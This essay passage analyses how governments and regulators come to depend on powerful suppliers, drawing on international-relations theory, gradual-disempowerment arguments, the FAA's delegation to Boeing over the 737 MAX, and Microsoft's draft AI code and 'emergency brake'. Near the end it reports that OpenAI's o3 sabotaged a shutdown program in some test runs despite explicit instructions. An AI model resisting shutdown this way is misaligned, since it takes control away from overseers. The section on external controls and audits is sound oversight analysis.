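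Ikenberry writes that such rules "limit the returns to power". A party can accept losing an election because the winner cannot use one victory to rule forever. Waltz thought losing was safe in this way only inside a state, but Ikenberry thinks institutions can make it somewhat safe between states too. He expects this to work best among democracies. He also expects it to work better when the winner is much stronger than other states, because it then has more to offer in exchange for cooperation and its neighbours have more reason to want limits on it.

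Realists have simpler explanations for the loyalty of America's allies after the Soviet collapse. The United States may have been too strong to resist, as Fiammenghi's curve implies, or it may have won support by offering protection and trade. Ikenberry concedes that it tried to bind other states while keeping itself as free as possible. In 2003 it invaded Iraq without clear authorisation from the UN Security Council, despite objections from France and Germany. NATO survived the quarrel, which fits Ikenberry's view that institutions last, but the rules did not restrain the United States when it cared most about the outcome.

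A country or company that leads in AI would have the strongest reason to bind itself if it expected its lead to shrink, because rules agreed now could protect its interests later. If it expected AI to extend its lead, it could wait. Agreed terms for suspending foreign access to AI models would be a small version of the restraint Ikenberry describes. America's allies had no such terms in June 2026.

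### Authority that followers can withdraw

*Hierarchy in International Relations* (Lake 2011) argues that weaker states accept a leader's authority as part of a bargain. The leader provides order, such as protection from attack, and its followers accept that it has a right to make some decisions for them. If it abuses that right, they can withdraw their consent, and it then has to rely on force, which takes more resources. An earlier article, *Escape from the State of Nature* (Lake 2007), tested part of this theory. It found that states in such relationships spent significantly less of their national income on defence than other states did, as one would expect if they had traded some independence for protection.

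But low military spending is weak evidence of consent. A state may spend little because it is taking advantage of an ally's protection, or because it could not defend itself however much it spent. Lake's measure of hierarchy also includes American troops stationed in a country, and those troops directly reduce the country's need for its own.

A follower may also be unable to leave when it wants to. When Hungary tried to leave the Warsaw Pact in 1956, the Soviet Union invaded. The United States removed its forces from France after France withdrew from NATO's military command in 1966, but France also had nuclear weapons and a large army of its own. A country that joins an alliance to save on its own defense can therefore find it harder to withdraw its consent later. The benefits ministry would be in the same position if it paid for its AI model by dismissing the caseworkers who could replace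 it.

### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over their institutions without any AI system seizing power. People influence governments and companies directly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because governments and companies need their work. States have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to fund schools and extend political rights.

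AI could first weaken the indirect influence workers have through the taxes they pay. Suppose workers provide 80 percent of a government's revenue, and a protest stops half of those payments. The government loses 40 percent of its revenue and probably has to negotiate. If most of the revenue comes from AI companies' profits instead, and workers provide only 10 percent, the same protest costs the government 5 percent. Elections might continue, but Kulveit and colleagues expect officials to depend increasingly on AI systems for advice and for drafting and enforcing laws. Companies that profit from replacing workers could also spend some of those profits on persuading politicians and the public to let them replace more.

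Kulveit and colleagues compare governments funded by AI profits to states that live on oil income, which depend less on taxpayers. The evidence on oil is mixed. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth made countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such effect in general. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm to democracy appeared after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income from foreign companies. If they are right, much depends on who collects the profits from AI. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, so institutions that are already strong may survive a shift to AI income.

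Pensioners are another counterexample. They do little paid work, but many democracies treat them well because they vote. However, those states still depend on working people, including the pensioners' own children, so this does not show that votes would be enough if hardly anyone worked.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that such accounts assume both uninterrupted progress in AI and a gradual loss of human power. Technical progress has been fast enough to make the first assumption reasonable, but the second does not follow from it. A capable model does not replace a judge until somebody changes the law or stops reading the judgments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition will push institutions to make such changes, because a country or firm that insists on human decisions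 may fall behind its rivals. They do not claim to have a plan to prevent this. Their argument gives people a reason to secure legal powers over AI while governments still need the public's cooperation, although a government could later repeal those powers.

### How the FAA came to rely on Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can refuse to certify an aircraft, but it has long depended on manufacturers to help it decide. American law lets it authorise a company's employees to check designs on the agency's behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and using them saves money. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for Boeing's new 737 MAX to employees whom Boeing paid and managed.

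The aircraft had an automatic system called MCAS that could push its nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail's horizontal stabiliser about four times as far each time it activated. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could trigger it repeatedly.

Some Boeing staff had seen signs of trouble with MCAS. In 2012 one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated by mistake in a simulator, and he described the result as catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 investigation found that several employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the simulator result, but found no evidence that they had told the agency.

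Boeing also admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the change to MCAS. The FAA therefore left the system out of a report on pilot training, and U.S. airlines' manuals did not mention it. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in an audit that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

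That crash killed 189 people in Indonesia in October 2018. In December the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency had warned pilots, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. Delegation helps explain why the FAA missed the original danger, but by December its own staff had identified a serious risk.

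There is no good evidence that the FAA gave up its checks in return for a favour, so the case does not meet the test for bandwagoning. Much of what happened looks like deference made worse by a shortage of engineers. But the House committee found that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts after Boeing objected, which is closer to regulatory capture.

Since Congress changed the law in December 2020, the FAA has had to approve the company employees who act on its behalf, companies may not interfere with those employees' work, and manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how often it can activate. The Department of Transportation OIG made 14 recommendations and lists two as still open, including one on how the FAA should handle new technology in older aircraft models.

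These reforms did not end the dependence. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure even while the FAA was deciding whether the aircraft could fly again. *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, describes a later audit that found weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories. The FAA took back final approval of each new 737 MAX in 2019, but in September 2025 it began letting Boeing do some of this work again.

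An AI regulator that relies on a developer's own tests would be in a similar position, and its job would be harder because the developer may change the model every few weeks.

### Matching safeguards to motives

The benefits ministry might stop checking its supplier out of fear, for gain, because it expects another agency to do the checking, or because its staff trust the model too much. A safeguard against one of these reasons may do nothing about the others. The table lists six possibilities, and most of the evidence for them comes from outside AI.

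| Safeguard | What it mainly addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to inspect | Fear, and bargains over inspection | Enough inspectors to carry it out |
| Separately funded auditors | Auditors' wish to keep their clients | A levy or public money |
| More than one supplier | Fear of losing the service | Duplicate contracts and integration |
| Staff who can work without the system | Dependence and loss of skill | Slower work and regular practice |
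| Triggers agreed in advance | Hesitation and disagreement | False alarms |
| Joint action by regulators | Fear of acting alone, and free-riding | Time and shared information |

#### Duties and auditors

When the law requires an inspection, a frightened official can tell the supplier that the decision is not theirs, and the ministry cannot trade the inspection away. Inspections can work well. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, reported 9.4 percent fewer injuries at California workplaces that the state had chosen at random for safety inspections than at similar, uninspected workplaces.

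But a legal duty does not guarantee enough staff to fulfil it. American law requires inspectors to examine every underground coal mine at least four times a year. In 2007 the Labor Department's inspector general found that the government had missed required inspections at 107 of 731 mines the year before, partly because it had too few inspectors.

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for paying auditors from a separate fund. Auditors hired by companies under the White House accord lack this protection. The cost need not be large. A levy of 0.1 percent on the annualised revenue that Anthropic reported in February 2026 would raise $14 million a year. Whoever controls the fund could still cut its money, so a levy fixed by law would protect auditors better than a yearly grant from a minister who wants to please the company.

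#### Alternatives to the supplier

In 2014 NASA hired two companies to build spacecraft to carry astronauts, giving Boeing a contract worth up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX one worth up to $2.6 billion. Ten years later, Boeing's Starliner capsule developed faults while two astronauts were at the International Space Station. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring them home safely, but NASA sent it back empty and used a SpaceX craft instead. The empty capsule landed without trouble, so the astronauts might have been fine. NASA could be cautious because it had another way to bring them back.

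A second AI supplier would help the benefits ministry only if the two models relied on different data centres and made different mistakes. Having two suppliers could also make it easier for a customer to escape one supplier's safety limits, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's.

Staff who can work without a system protect an institution if every supplier fails. In March 2019, criminals locked the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, and demanded a ransom. The company was able to refuse because its workers knew how to work by hand and kept much of its production going. The attack still cost it tens of millions of dollars.

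Suppose the benefits ministry handles a million claims a year and its caseworkers decide 5 percent of them without the model. At half an hour per claim, that takes 25,000 hours a year, the work of about 15 full-time staff. During a shutdown, they could handle urgent claims and train others, though they could not replace the model.

#### Agreeing to act before a crisis

Triggers agreed in advance help when officials recognise a danger but cannot agree on what to do. The ministry might decide to suspend the model if more than 3 percent of a random sample of refusals are wrong. An official who follows this rule does not have to win a new argument each time or take all the blame for the disruption.

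Triggers can fail if they measure the wrong thing, as they have in banking. Since 1991, American law has required regulators to restrict banks whose capital falls below set levels and usually to take over those that have almost none left. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2011 that these rules had not prevented widespread losses in the financial crisis, partly because a bank's capital falls only after its problems have begun. A company can also abandon triggers that it set for itself, as Anthropic did when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

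Joint action makes it harder for a supplier to punish one regulator, and an advance agreement solved both problems in the six-agency example. The 737 MAX case offers some real-world evidence. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the EU did so the next day. Dozens of countries had acted before the United States followed on 13 March. The same threshold effect that can lead institutions to give up oversight one after another probably helped the groundings spread, although the regulators were also reacting to the same crash.

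Before the crashes, however, many of these regulators had largely accepted the FAA's judgement that the aircraft was safe. Cooperation adds little if everyone relies on the same assessment. The EU's regulator later did its own review and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA. The delay cost airlines money, but the second review could catch mistakes in the first.

An inspection duty and a small trained staff are probably the first priorities for a ministry with little money. Without staff who can judge a model, the ministry could not tell whether an auditor was right, a trigger had been reached, or a second supplier was better.

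### Microsoft's draft code and the emergency brake

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct" for the models it develops itself. Its guiding idea is that "people matter more than AI", and the company cited recent hacking campaigns carried out with AI agents as a reason not to delay (Hürriyet Daily News, *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct*, 2026). The 37-page code should guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, described it as a constitution of sorts (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

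Microsoft's draft code for its models puts human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and the completion of its task, THE Journal reports. A model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around its rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, so there is no evidence of whether its models will follow it. The company can also rewrite the code at any time.

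In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposes controls that do not depend on a model obeying. He compares an advanced model to a powerful employee, who might make a mistake or come under an attacker's control. Companies already limit what such employees can do and record their actions. Nadella wants organisations to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", with software outside the model enforcing permissions. He also wants an "emergency brake" so that an authorised person can always pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task.

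Keeping the means of stopping a model outside it is sensible. In 2025 Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown program in 7 of 100 test runs, although the researchers had explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Nadella also recommends that no important outcome depend on a single model, that models leave records nobody can alter, and that audits not rely on the model under review. Microsoft would profit from this advice because it sells cloud and security services that could help companies follow it, but the advice is consistent with the evidence on suppliers and auditors.

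The proposal lets each organisation choose who is authorised to stop its model, and that person may have the same reasons to hesitate as everyone else. Suppose the benefits ministry's model starts refusing valid claims the day before payments are due. Stopping it could delay money for thousands of families and anger the minister, and an official who waits can blame the supplier. The official is more likely to stop the model if the ministry has already decided when to do so and can keep paying existing claimants while caseworkers review the refusals.
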